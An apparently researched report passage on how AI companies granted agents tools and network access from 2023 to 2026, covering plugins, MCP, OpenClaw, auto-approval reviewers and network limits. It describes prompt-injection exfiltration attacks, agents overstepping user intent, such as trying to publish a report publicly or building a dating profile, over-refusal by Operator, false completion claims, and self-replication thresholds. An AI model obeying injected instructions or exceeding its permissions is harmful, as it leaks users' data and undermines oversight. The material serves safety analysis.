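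The model was not very good at using computers. On OSWorld, a test of realistic computer tasks, it succeeded 14.9 percent of the time, or 22 percent when Anthropic allowed more steps, compared with about 72 percent for people. While Anthropic was filming demonstrations, the model accidentally stopped one recording and lost all the footage. In another demonstration, it abandoned a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park. Testers thought people might eventually use the model to create accounts or spread content on a large scale, or to get past age checks, but judged none of these risks imminent.

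### The argument for gradual exposure

Anthropic treated this weakness as a reason to release computer use early. It argued that introducing the ability while models still needed only Level 2 safeguards was probably better than adding it for the first time to a model with much more serious risks. In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had argued more generally that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt while the stakes are relatively low.

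The argument is strongest if very capable models will eventually have full use of computers whatever any one company does now. Developers can then either widen access in steps, starting with weak models, or keep models disconnected until they connect a strong one. If they go step by step, the early failures are mostly things like lost recordings and misdirected emails, and engineers can use them to improve confirmations, filters and allowlists. Banks, websites and legislators also see what agents do and can respond. If developers wait, everyone first encounters these problems with a model that can do serious damage, and nobody has practice in stopping it. Testing before release helps, but attackers and ordinary users always try things that testers did not think of.

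Gradual exposure can also be a reason to hold a model back. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, argues that this cautious release already followed a philosophy of gradual exposure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*.

The argument depends on lessons from weak agents applying to strong ones. A commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model* doubted that agents would keep breaking tasks into simple steps that people can follow, and expected developers to train them on whole tasks by trial and error instead. If so, safeguards that rely on reading an agent's steps might work on early agents but fail on later ones.

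Lessons are also useful only if a company can act on them, and access is hard to withdraw once people depend on it. *ChatGPT plugins the beginning of the end* warned that any outage would become "economically unacceptable" and that there was "no way back". A company that finds a serious flaw while it has a thousand testers can switch the product off that afternoon. Once many thousands of businesses have built their work around the product, switching it off does certain and immediate harm to prevent harm that may never happen, and customers may move to a competitor. In an extreme case, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) warn in a report on later tests by the team that had examined GPT-4, it may become much harder to limit what a model can do once it can acquire resources and copy itself.

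Companies sometimes pull back. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports one case, but pausing training does not remove anything that customers already use. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared OpenAI to an oil company that carries on as usual while planning to do an excellent job on climate change at an indefinite date. Such a company might wait for conclusive proof of a crisis that never comes.

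A stopping rule set in advance would answer much of this objection. Anthropic came closest to having one, because its case for releasing computer use depended on models needing only Level 2 safeguards. It acknowledged that computer use might worsen the risks of models at Level 3 or 4, but did not commit to withholding it from those models.

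## How plugins and agent frameworks moved the decision outside the labs

OpenAI's limits on its 2023 browser and code interpreter did not apply to programmers who paid to use its models through an API, an interface that lets a program send text to a model and get text back. They could write a program that carried out any instructions in the model's replies, and give that program as much access as they liked.

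### A minimal agent

An agent can be very short. In pseudocode:

```
messages = [the user's task]
loop:
    reply = ask_model(messages, tool_descriptions)
    add reply to messages
    if reply contains no tool request:
        show reply to the user and stop
    if permitted(reply.request):
        result = run(reply.request)
    else:
        result = "request refused"
    add result to messages
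```

Suppose the task is to find out why a website is slow and fix it. On the first pass, the model outputs a request to read a log file, so the program reads the file and adds its contents to the messages. On the second pass, the model receives the task, its earlier request and the log, and outputs a request to restart the database. Once the site is fast again, the model writes a reply with no request, and the loop ends.

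Only `ask_model` has to run on the AI company's computers. The developer writes the rest, including `permitted`, which could request a person's approval, check an allowlist or approve everything. The agent would still work if the developer deleted that check.

The AI company sees much more than it controls. The program sends it the whole list of messages with each request, including every tool result, but the company cannot check what those results mean. A tool named "send_email" might send real mail or write to a test file, and the company would see the same text either way.

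### LangChain, Auto-GPT and the plugin store

Harrison Chase released LangChain, a free code library for connecting language models to other software, in October 2022, five months before OpenAI announced plugins. By April 2023 LangChain was a company that investors valued at $200 million or more. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, a week after the plugins announcement. Auto-GPT ran GPT-4 in a loop. The user typed in an objective and up to five smaller goals, and the program split these into tasks, searched the web and saved files. It soon became the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub.

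Before Auto-GPT, people who used GPT-4 through ChatGPT had only the tools OpenAI gave them. Whoever ran Auto-GPT decided what it could reach. OpenAI could still close the paid account that the program needed, but nobody needed the company's permission first.

One user told an Auto-GPT agent, ChaosGPT, to destroy humanity. It reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and posted disparaging tweets about people, but it wasn't capable enough to do much with its access. Auto-GPT often got stuck repeating the same subtask, and it failed a journalist's test of finding a public figure's email address. In 2023, weak models did more than any limit on access to keep such agents harmless.

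OpenAI kept more control over plugins, because it decided which ones to list in ChatGPT's plugin store. In their 2023 study *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner worked out how users, plugins and the platform could attack one another. They then found real plugins that showed the potential for such attacks, though this doesn't mean the developers intended harm. Reviewing a plugin before listing it offers limited protection, because the plugin runs on its developer's own server and the developer can change it later. Plugins could also be dangerous in combination. In May 2023 a security researcher showed that a web page read through one plugin could make ChatGPT fetch a user's email through another.

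The plugin store, where OpenAI had the most power to refuse access, was also not very popular. The programmer and blogger Willison (2023) used ChatGPT's browser and code interpreter every day but found no outside plugin worth keeping. He quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that plugins had not yet found their market.

### Function calling

In June 2023 OpenAI made agents much easier to build. Early agent programs had to prompt a model to write its requests in a fixed format, which it did not always do. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced versions of GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo that the company had trained to recognise when a tool was needed and to write a properly structured request. In one example, the model converted "Email Anya to see if she wants to get coffee next Friday" into a call to a function that sends email. Less than three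 months earlier, OpenAI had considered it too risky to let its own browser submit forms.

OpenAI acknowledged the danger of prompt injection. It suggested that developers use only trusted tools and ask the user to confirm before the model sends an email, posts online or buys anything. This advice was sensible but not binding. Developers had been able to refuse access since they could first write the loop, but now OpenAI officially supported the loop while leaving its main safeguard to them. The change spread quickly because two weeks later OpenAI automatically moved applications that used the standard model names to the new versions.

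Many developers ended up in this position. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* reports that by late 2025 more than 1.1 million public projects on GitHub used a software development kit for language models, nearly three times as many as a year earlier.

### The Model Context Protocol

With function calling, developers still had to write a separate connector for each service. If ten AI applications each need to reach 100 services, that could mean 1,000 connectors. With a common standard, each application and each service only has to implement the standard once, for a total of 110 implementations.

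Anthropic released such a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. The company argued that even the best models were "constrained by their isolation from data", and it treated that isolation as an obstacle to remove for customers. A month earlier, it had described keeping a model off the internet during training as a safety measure.

In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the AI application that uses them. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Willison, 2024) describes the first working version, in which Anthropic's desktop app started servers on the user's computer. Each server gave the model a list of its tools, and the model could then send requests to it. Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and several other systems. Four months later, MCP added support for servers on other machines and a standard way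 for servers to check who was connecting.

Under the plugin system, a company built a plugin and OpenAI decided whether to list it. With MCP, anyone can write a server for a service that accepts outside requests, and a user can install it without asking either the AI company or the service. The service can still block the server by withholding or cancelling the password or key it needs. Anthropic gave up control of the standard in December 2025, when it donated MCP to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. By then MCP had 10,000 active servers, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot supported it, according to the Model Context Protocol Blog (2025).

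Use grew sharply over the following year. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, report that monthly downloads of the MCP software kits rose from over 90 million in November 2025 to over 700 million a year later. Downloads overstate the number of people involved because automated systems fetch the same software repeatedly. Tool calls are a better measure. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), ChatGPT users made 98 times as many in August 2026 as in January. The official registry listed 64,935 servers in mid-November 2026, according to *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025). One server that Soria Parra and Delimarsky describe lets people direct robot dogs and industrial machines in ordinary language.

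Services have gained some control of their own. Through a feature called elicitation, a server can pause mid-task to ask the user a question. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Claude的MCP迎来升级* (2026), gives the example of GitHub, which can require the user to type a project's name before an agent deletes it. This is a good check because the service enforces it regardless of the model. But it works only if the agent uses that server. An agent with a terminal and the user's login might delete the project another way.

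Server owners can now also influence how the model behaves. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced that servers can supply "skills", or written instructions, along with their tools. These instructions update with the server, so users don't need to reinstall anything, but the model may later follow different instructions from the ones it had when the user connected the server.

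### Agents on people's own computers

ChatGPT's 2023 code interpreter ran behind OpenAI's firewall, where only OpenAI could change the settings. In April 2025, OpenAI released Codex as a program that runs on users' own machines, as Anthropic's Claude Code does. By March 2026, more than two million people used Codex in some form each week. A coding agent on a laptop works among the owner's files and saved passwords. The company controls only the agent's starting settings, and the owner can change most of them unless an employer has locked them.

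OpenClaw, a personal agent that became popular in early 2026, leaves even the starting settings to people outside the labs. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025 under another name. It runs on the user's computer, receives instructions through messaging apps such as Signal and Telegram, and works with models from Anthropic, OpenAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek. It needs broad access to email, calendars and similar services to be useful. By early March 2026, GitHub users had made 47,700 copies of the project to modify or build on. Its licence allows this, so even its maintainers can't impose a limit on everyone who uses it.

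One OpenClaw maintainer warned that the project was "far too dangerous" for anyone who didn't know how to use a command line to use safely. A computer science student told his OpenClaw agent to explore platforms for agents, and later found that it had made him a dating profile and was screening matches. Cisco's security researchers tested a third-party OpenClaw skill and found that it sent data elsewhere without the user's knowledge. They also found that the skill repository had too little vetting to keep out malicious submissions. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, was easier to install, but its sandbox was still off by default.

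If one AI company refuses to serve an OpenClaw user, the user can switch to another company's model and keep the same tools. The computer's owner has more control than the AI company. In March 2026 Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, while some local governments were promoting an industry around it.

### What became of human approval

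Developers of coding agents at first relied on the user to approve each step. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the product originally asked by default before every file change and terminal command. The user's approval corresponds to `permitted` in the pseudocode.

Users approved nearly every request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93 percent, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the rate at 97 percent. Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude proposed before starting work, so they seem to exercise judgement when the question is rare and easy to understand, though some of those rejections were presumably about taste and not safety.

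In June 2026 about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule to let certain commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything, since a Python program can delete files or send data as easily as a terminal command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

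Users tend to give agents more freedom as they gain experience. The Decoder reports from Anthropic's data that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this rises above 40 percent after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for beginners. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users intervening when something goes wrong instead of checking each step. This is a reasonable way to supervise a slow task whose mistakes can be undone, but it doesn't help if the first bad step deletes a database.

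Anthropic also tested how well people review commands. An outside firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in the session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Even if real users do several times better, they would still miss many dangerous commands.

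### Automatic approval

Anthropic's answer was auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions so the user doesn't have to. The reviewing model receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Changes to files inside the project go ahead without review. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person.

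In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers caught only six that it missed. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap is too large for small flaws in the experiment's design to explain. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

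Auto mode did worse in an earlier test, missing 17 percent of 52 real cases Anthropic had collected in which Claude went beyond what its user wanted. Usually it identified the danger but interpreted the user's permission too broadly. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some code as consent to overwrite the project's history. The first stage of the review, used alone, would have missed only 6.6 percent of the cases, but it would also have blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions. Adding a second stage cut those needless blocks to 0.4 percent, and Anthropic accepted the extra misses in exchange. It admitted that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who check every action.

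Willison agrees that constant confirmation requests don't make people behave safely, but points out that the automatic reviewer in the larger experiment still let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through. Such a reviewer can cause a disaster just as a person who approves everything can, and it makes leaving an agent alone for hours more tempting.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and small-team users of Claude Code in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Companies that used auto mode produced about 25 percent more finished code changes. Gwern had predicted that businesses would drop human approval where waiting for a person cost them the most, and programming was one of the first fields where they did.

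Auto mode also gives the AI company back some of the control it had passed to users. Anthropic writes the default rules and runs the reviewing model. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode stopped it. The reviewer also sets aside users' rules if they are broad enough to let any program run. Users can still leave auto mode at any time, unless their employer prevents it.

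### Models that anyone can download

In all these cases, a company still runs `ask_model`. That changes if a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and someone runs them on their own hardware. The developer then sees no messages and has no account to close. It can't switch the model off or add a filter later, and it can ask users to keep the model offline but can't make them do so.

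Before publishing a model, the developer can still leave dangerous material out of its training or teach it to refuse certain tasks, but people with the weights can train it further and weaken those refusals. Cost is a more practical limit. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many people rent a downloadable model from a hosting company, which can refuse customers much as OpenAI can. Websites and banks can also block an agent, whatever model it runs on.

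Agent frameworks are free as well, so connecting a published model to tools takes little effort. Chinese developers adapted OpenClaw to DeepSeek's models, whose weights are public. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore assume that someone will give the model a terminal and open internet access. The lack of tools at release cannot count as a safeguard, and tests of the model without tools will understate what it can do.

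### What AI companies can still refuse

AI companies still have some control over access. Most of the agents described here depend on a model that runs on a company's servers, so the company can watch how the model is used more closely than most software makers can, and close the account of anyone who misuses it. The model also writes each tool request on those servers, so a filter can withhold a dangerous request before the developer's program receives it.

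Companies can also run the tools themselves. OpenAI's dots each have a cloud computer, so OpenAI controls both `run` and `ask_model` and can set network limits that users cannot remove. Many people prefer a hosted agent because it is easier to set up, so convenience can help companies keep control. Default settings matter too, though the figures from Claude Code show how many users change defaults that get in their way.

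These powers work best against a single user who does something obviously harmful through one account. They are weaker when each request looks innocent, as when an agent reads a file in one step and uploads it in another, or when a user splits the work among several companies' models. Closing an account also matters less when a similar model is available elsewhere. An AI company can still refuse specific users or requests, but it can no longer decide that a model it sells to the public will have no tools.

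## How access was decided for the agents of 2025 and 2026

AI companies could no longer control everything that customers connected to their models, but they still chose what their own products could reach at launch. For most of the agents they released in 2025 and 2026, they published the limits they had kept and their reasons. OpenAI's first two agents of 2025 were Operator, which could act on websites, and deep research, which wrote long reports from online sources and could only read websites.

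### Operator and deep research

Before releasing Operator in January 2025, OpenAI considered which severe risks access to a browser could plausibly increase. It reused GPT-4o's ratings for persuasion and hacking because Operator was based on that model. It ran new tests for biological threats and for the ability to acquire resources and replicate. Operator completed 1 percent of the biological tasks, which required outside resources such as design software or a DNA supplier. It created a Bitcoin wallet in 10 percent of attempts, compared with 86 percent for GPT-4o. Trouble reading screenshots spoiled its DNA test and made it misread wallet addresses. OpenAI rated both newly tested risks "Low".

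The browser gave the model more places to act but made it worse at some tasks. The low ratings therefore depended partly on a weakness that a better model might not have, even with the same access. In May, OpenAI (2025) replaced Operator's model with one based on o3 and kept the same layers of safeguards.

OpenAI also limited Operator at first to a small group of users it could watch closely. Its outside testers had used mock websites and emails to avoid causing real harm, so they might have missed the worst dangers of live use. The company also made the model very cautious. Operator needlessly refused 45 percent of harmless test requests, compared with 10 percent for GPT-4o.

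Seven weeks later, OpenAI offered the same model to selected developers through its API. They could run it on a whole computer instead of in OpenAI's browser, change its standing instructions and use it on a larger scale. OpenAI warned that this could worsen the damage from prompt injection and make spam or fraud easier to automate. It supplied an isolated environment but did not require developers to use it. The API kept the older model when Operator moved to o3, so for a time developers had wider access but a weaker model than Operator's users.

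OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes a stricter limit on reading web pages than OpenAI had placed on ChatGPT's 2023 browser. That browser could only fetch pages, but fetching a page can also send information, because a web address can contain any text and the site's owner can see which addresses visitors request. If a user asked about some code and included a password, a malicious page could contain instructions for the model to open an address on the attacker's site with the password in it. The attacker could then read the password in the site's records. OpenAI prevented this by not letting deep research construct addresses or visit arbitrary ones. Deep research's Python tool also ran offline.

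These limits protect the user's secrets but do not affect what the user does with the report. One tester used deep research to find the social media channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. OpenAI also worried that the product could assemble scattered facts about a private person into a detailed profile. It relied on refusals, a blocklist and monitoring against these dangers. OpenAI rated deep research "Medium" in all four of its risk categories, including biological threats.

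### ChatGPT agent's biology rating

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, combined deep research's reading with Operator's browser and added a terminal. It had a newer model and more tools, so either could have caused its precautionary "High" rating for biological and chemical risk.

The best evidence that the tools made a difference came from SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models on biology. Eight of its staff used a version of the agent without trained refusals. OpenAI reports that they found it about as good as o3 on tasks where finding and combining sources helped little, and better where it helped a lot. On ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Both failed on a set of hard virology questions.

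Ten questions is a tiny sample, and SecureBio had picked ones that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any other model. The tests also don't separate the effect of having a browser from the effect of being better at using one, since OpenAI had trained the agent for research. Still, being able to read online seems to have mattered more than being able to take actions. Seven invited experts rated the agent close to a specialist at answering biology questions but found it weaker at tasks such as operating design software, partly because of technical faults.

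OpenAI's other ratings suggest that the underlying model mattered more than web access. Deep research could browse in February 2025 but was rated only "Medium". In November, the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) applied the "High" biology rating to a coding model whose network access was off by default. OpenAI had already given GPT-5 the same rating. Browsing was therefore not enough for a "High" rating, and a product could get one without having it on by default. OpenAI revised its framework between February and July, so the February rating isn't strictly comparable with the later ones. But OpenAI's own explanation also supports the model's importance, since it called ChatGPT agent an incremental improvement on models that were already "on the cusp" of the "High" level. Better research ability probably took the agent past that threshold.

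OpenAI kept the agent's browser after the rating, but trained the model to refuse dangerous biology requests and added two automatic filters. A fast filter flagged content related to biology, and a slower reasoning model then checked whether that content was dangerous. Both covered the agent's tool calls as well as its conversation with the user. In tests, the first filter caught 96 percent of biology content, and the second caught 84 percent of dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set.

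OpenAI described the agent's restricted terminal network access, its disabled memory and the requirement that users watch it on sensitive sites as protections against prompt injection, and said it might revisit each of them. It also planned a less restricted version for vetted researchers in fields such as biodefence, so access to dangerous biology would depend on who the user was.

### Codex goes online

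When OpenAI launched its coding agent Codex in May 2025, the agent had no internet access while it worked. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) lists this limit as a safeguard against three of the product's four main risks. A malicious user could not use Codex to flood a website with traffic or break into a live system, and Codex could not cause similar damage by accident, such as by deleting a remote database. Injected instructions could come only from the user's own code, the software it depended on or the setup, and an agent that obeyed them could not send the code to an attacker. Disconnection does not help with the fourth risk, that Codex would falsely claim to have finished a task.

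On 3 June, 18 days after the launch, OpenAI let users switch on internet access during tasks, according to an update to *Introducing Codex* (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) lists the intended uses as installing and upgrading software packages and running tests that need outside resources. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card, OpenAI explained that it had kept Codex offline at first to reduce risks while it gathered feedback, and that users had replied that they "understand these risks and want the flexibility" to choose. An offline agent could not, for example, fetch a package that the user had forgotten to install during setup.

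That example justifies access to package libraries but not to the whole internet. OpenAI's settings let users grant only that narrower access, by switching it on for one project and restricting it to an allowlist. OpenAI warns that any access brings risks of prompt injection, stolen code or passwords, malicious software, and code whose licence restricts its use. In its example, a user asks Codex to fix a reported bug, but the report includes a command that sends the latest code change to a stranger's server. Willison thought OpenAI's default of no access, with an optional allowlist, looked sensible.

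An allowlist would stop the attack in OpenAI's example if the stranger's server were not on it. However, *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case*, by the security company PromptArmor, warns that OpenAI's ready-made list still leaves several ways to leak data, and that researchers have demonstrated working attacks. Users can also block requests that send data, but a request to fetch a page can leak data too, as the deep research example shows.

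Making network access optional also meant that the limit no longer stopped users who wanted to attack a website, since they could turn access on. Programmers who left access off kept the same protection against accidents and outside attackers. In May, OpenAI had counted the network limit as a safeguard against harmful users. When it described the default setting in November, it mentioned prompt injection, data leaks and accidental connections to malicious sites. Against harmful users, it then had to rely on trained refusals, monitoring and closing accounts.

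Network access stayed off by default long after the ban on it ended. OpenAI recommended that developers keep it off with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and it was still off by default in the cloud for the later GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Anthropic adds users in stages

As Anthropic gave Claude more access in 2025, it mostly managed the expansion by limiting how many people could use each new tool at first. It added web search in March, initially only for paying users in the United States. Claude Code began as a limited research preview in February and became generally available in May. OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code started with nearly opposite safeguards. Codex worked alone in a sealed container on OpenAI's servers, while Claude Code worked on the programmer's own machine and asked before changing files or running commands.

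In August 2025 Anthropic began testing an extension that let Claude use the Chrome browser, with 1,000 subscribers to its most expensive individual plan. Operator had used a separate browser on OpenAI's servers, but the extension worked in the user's own browser, where the user was often already signed in to email and other accounts. Anthropic blocked it from some types of sites, including financial services, and had it ask the user before publishing or buying anything. The company said it started small mainly because of prompt injection, since its own tests could not reproduce everything Claude would encounter on the live web. By the end of the year, it had opened the extension to all paying subscribers.

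As with OpenAI's first plugins, the small pilot limited how many people a flaw could hurt. The blocked sites and the confirmations protected each participant, and Anthropic could keep both safeguards after the pilot ended.

### Disconnection as a setting

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (February 2026) announced a setting that removes most of ChatGPT's live connections. OpenAI first offered it to organisations, mainly for people whom skilled attackers might target, such as executives and security teams, and extended it to personal accounts in June. Lockdown Mode switches off deep research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files, and replaces live browsing with stored copies of web pages.

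Suppose an employee asks ChatGPT to compare a confidential price list with competitors' prices, and one competitor's page contains a hidden instruction to send the list to an outside address. In normal mode, OpenAI relies on the model to ignore the instruction, and on other checks to stop the request if the model obeys. In Lockdown Mode, the model may still read the instruction in a stored copy of the page and obey it, and the employee might get a wrong answer, but the request containing the price list never leaves OpenAI's network.

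Willison (2026) approved of this design because it does not depend on an AI system's judgement, which a clever enough attack can defeat. To steal data this way, an attacker needs a model with access to private data, a way to feed it text, and a way to get the data out. Willison argued that the last is by far the easiest to remove without making the product much less useful. He also pointed out that offering Lockdown Mode implies that ChatGPT's default settings do not give robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI had nearly admitted this when it wrote that the industry had not yet fully addressed the risks of some network features.

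OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that data could still leak through connected apps or unforeseen combinations of features when the setting is on. In company accounts, administrators decide which apps remain available, because some important work depends on them. Users with personal accounts can turn the protection off for a single chat. Lockdown Mode does not affect Codex's network access, so a person who uses both has to manage two separate limits.

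OpenAI also began labelling some network features, including internet access in Codex, "Elevated Risk". It said it would remove a label once better security made the feature safe enough for general use. Until then, it wanted users to decide whether to accept the risk.

Three months after Lockdown Mode reached personal accounts, OpenAI applied the same principle to its dots, letting users decide how much the agents could access and do on their own. Press coverage presented dots as OpenAI's answer to Muse, Meta's competing personal agent. OpenAI now offered customers a choice between its most connected assistant and a nearly disconnected one.

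### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic's most restrictive decision of 2026 limited who could use Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic trained it as a general-purpose model, but it turned out to be extremely good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives these skills as the main reason for not releasing the model to the public. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing with 11 other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's safety framework did not require this restriction.

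Anthropic had also delayed its own staff's access to the model. Before letting them use an early version widely, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, which it had never done for an earlier model. A day is short for such a check, but the check is useful because employees' agents can reach important systems and most published access decisions cover only customers.

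Taking away Mythos Preview's tools would not have worked well as an alternative, because a model can find a flaw by reading a program's code and write out an attack for a person to use. Customers also run most tools themselves, so Anthropic could not have kept a publicly sold model offline. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes what happened when the institute gave the model access to a simulated company network and told it to attack. In three of ten attempts, the model completed all 32 steps of an attack that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. No earlier model had completed every step. The network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be harder to attack.

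Limiting a model to selected users reduces the chance that someone will attempt an attack, but also withholds the model from most defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need such abilities. Anthropic said at the time that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

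Anthropic changed its mind two months after announcing Mythos Preview. On 9 June 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved users. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable's safeguards are meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology, and that Anthropic lifts some of them for Mythos. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*, Anthropic said it had improved the safeguards until they were "robust enough for a general release". *Behold Mythos!* adds that Anthropic does not consider the precautions perfect.

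A programmer can connect either Fable or Mythos to a terminal with open internet access. The two versions differ in which requests they will carry out and for whom. These restrictions address hacking better than a network limit does, because defenders need the same tools as attackers. But safety then depends on Fable's filters and refusals working every time, and on Anthropic approving the right people for Mythos.

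### Defaults and demand

| Product and launch date | Access at launch | Later change | Stated reason for the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Browser on OpenAI's servers, for a small group | Selected developers could run the model on a whole computer from March 2025 | Harmful tasks, mistakes and prompt injection |
| Deep research, February 2025 | Reading the web, but no arbitrary addresses; offline Python | Off in Lockdown Mode | Data leaks and attacks through code |
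| Claude Code, February 2025 | The user's own machine, with approval for changes and commands | Automatic review became the default for most users in August 2026 | Keeping the user in control |
| Codex, May 2025 | Cloud container, offline during tasks | Optional internet access from June 2025 | Misuse, mistakes and prompt injection |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Browser, connected apps and a nearly offline terminal | Off in Lockdown Mode | Mainly prompt injection |
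| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | The user's own browser, for 1,000 subscribers | All paying subscribers by the end of 2025 | Prompt injection |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Tools of the partner's choice, for cybersecurity only | Public version with stronger safeguards in June 2026 | Hacking ability |
| Dots, September 2026 | Cloud computer, browser and the apps a user connects | Sign-in through a password manager | User control over apps and independent actions |

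Companies usually loosened a limit by making it optional or admitting more users, and they often kept the cautious setting as the default. This was easiest when the product was still useful under that setting. Codex can do much of its work offline because the user's code is already in the container, but a personal agent that cannot reach any website is of little use. The defaults therefore seem to reflect what each product needs as well as how dangerous its access is, so a coding agent that is offline by default is not necessarily more dangerous than a personal agent that starts with a browser.

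Defaults also protect better against some dangers than others. They protect people who never open the settings, probably including many who would not recognise a prompt injection. They help much less if a product constantly reminds users that the limit is slowing them down, as Claude Code's permission prompts did. A user who intends harm can change the defaults, as was possible in Codex.

The clearest record of customers asking for more access is OpenAI's account of Codex, but OpenAI did not publish how many users asked or whether they wanted the whole internet or just a few package sites. The speed of the change suggests that OpenAI may have planned the option before the launch. The company also acknowledged that businesses depend on connected apps, which explains why administrators can keep some of them in Lockdown Mode.

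Elsewhere, commercial pressure is a reasonable inference but has not been documented as a cause. Anthropic attributed Fable's release to better safeguards, which it had spent two months working on, but it also had an obvious interest in selling its best model beyond a small group of partners. Competition with Muse may also have encouraged OpenAI to give dots so much access, but the press comparisons show only that the two products were rivals.

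## How safety frameworks and laws count tools

When OpenAI gave Codex internet access, the model stayed the same but could reach far more. Whether this kind of change requires a new safety assessment depends on how the company's safety framework and any applicable law treat tools. The main frameworks and laws mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, and treat tools as one of the conditions for testing it. None of them requires a particular set of safeguards for any model with a browser or a terminal. One of Anthropic's 2026 thresholds comes closest to an exception, because it depends partly on access to sensitive assets.

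### Testing as if an attacker had the tools

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels with stricter safeguards at each level. A model reached Level 3 if it could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself. It also reached Level 3 if it met either condition after extra work costing less than 1 percent of what its training cost. Anthropic's examples of such work were "fine-tuning, scaffolding, tool use, and prompt engineering". Scaffolding is the software around a model, such as an agent loop. Testers of a model that cost $100 million to train therefore had to consider what it could do after someone spent up to $1 million improving and equipping it.

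Under this rule, a company cannot lower a model's level by leaving tools out of the product. Anthropic's concern was that thieves could attach any tools to a stolen model. The same reasoning applies to customers who run their own tools. Limits on access could still count at a later stage, when outside experts tested the product under realistic conditions with its safeguards on.

The replication test followed the same approach. A model crossed the threshold if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks similar to those ARC had given GPT-4, with nobody trying to stop it. Anthropic noted that this condition significantly limited the risk, since it expected a model that barely passed to be unable to survive for long in the real world or get past even simple security measures. Anthropic relied on security to contain the model.

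In 2023, Anthropic also promised to repeat its tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that includes better methods as well as more computing. It would also test every three months to track "fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements", so better tools were a reason to retest an old model.

### Fewer tests, done better

Version 2.0 took effect in October 2024, the month Claude gained the ability to use a computer. It changed replication from a threshold to a "checkpoint" that would prompt further testing, because Anthropic no longer thought the abilities it had originally listed needed Level 3 safeguards. It also extended the testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic said it had finished its latest tests three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability. It also admitted that some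 tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques.
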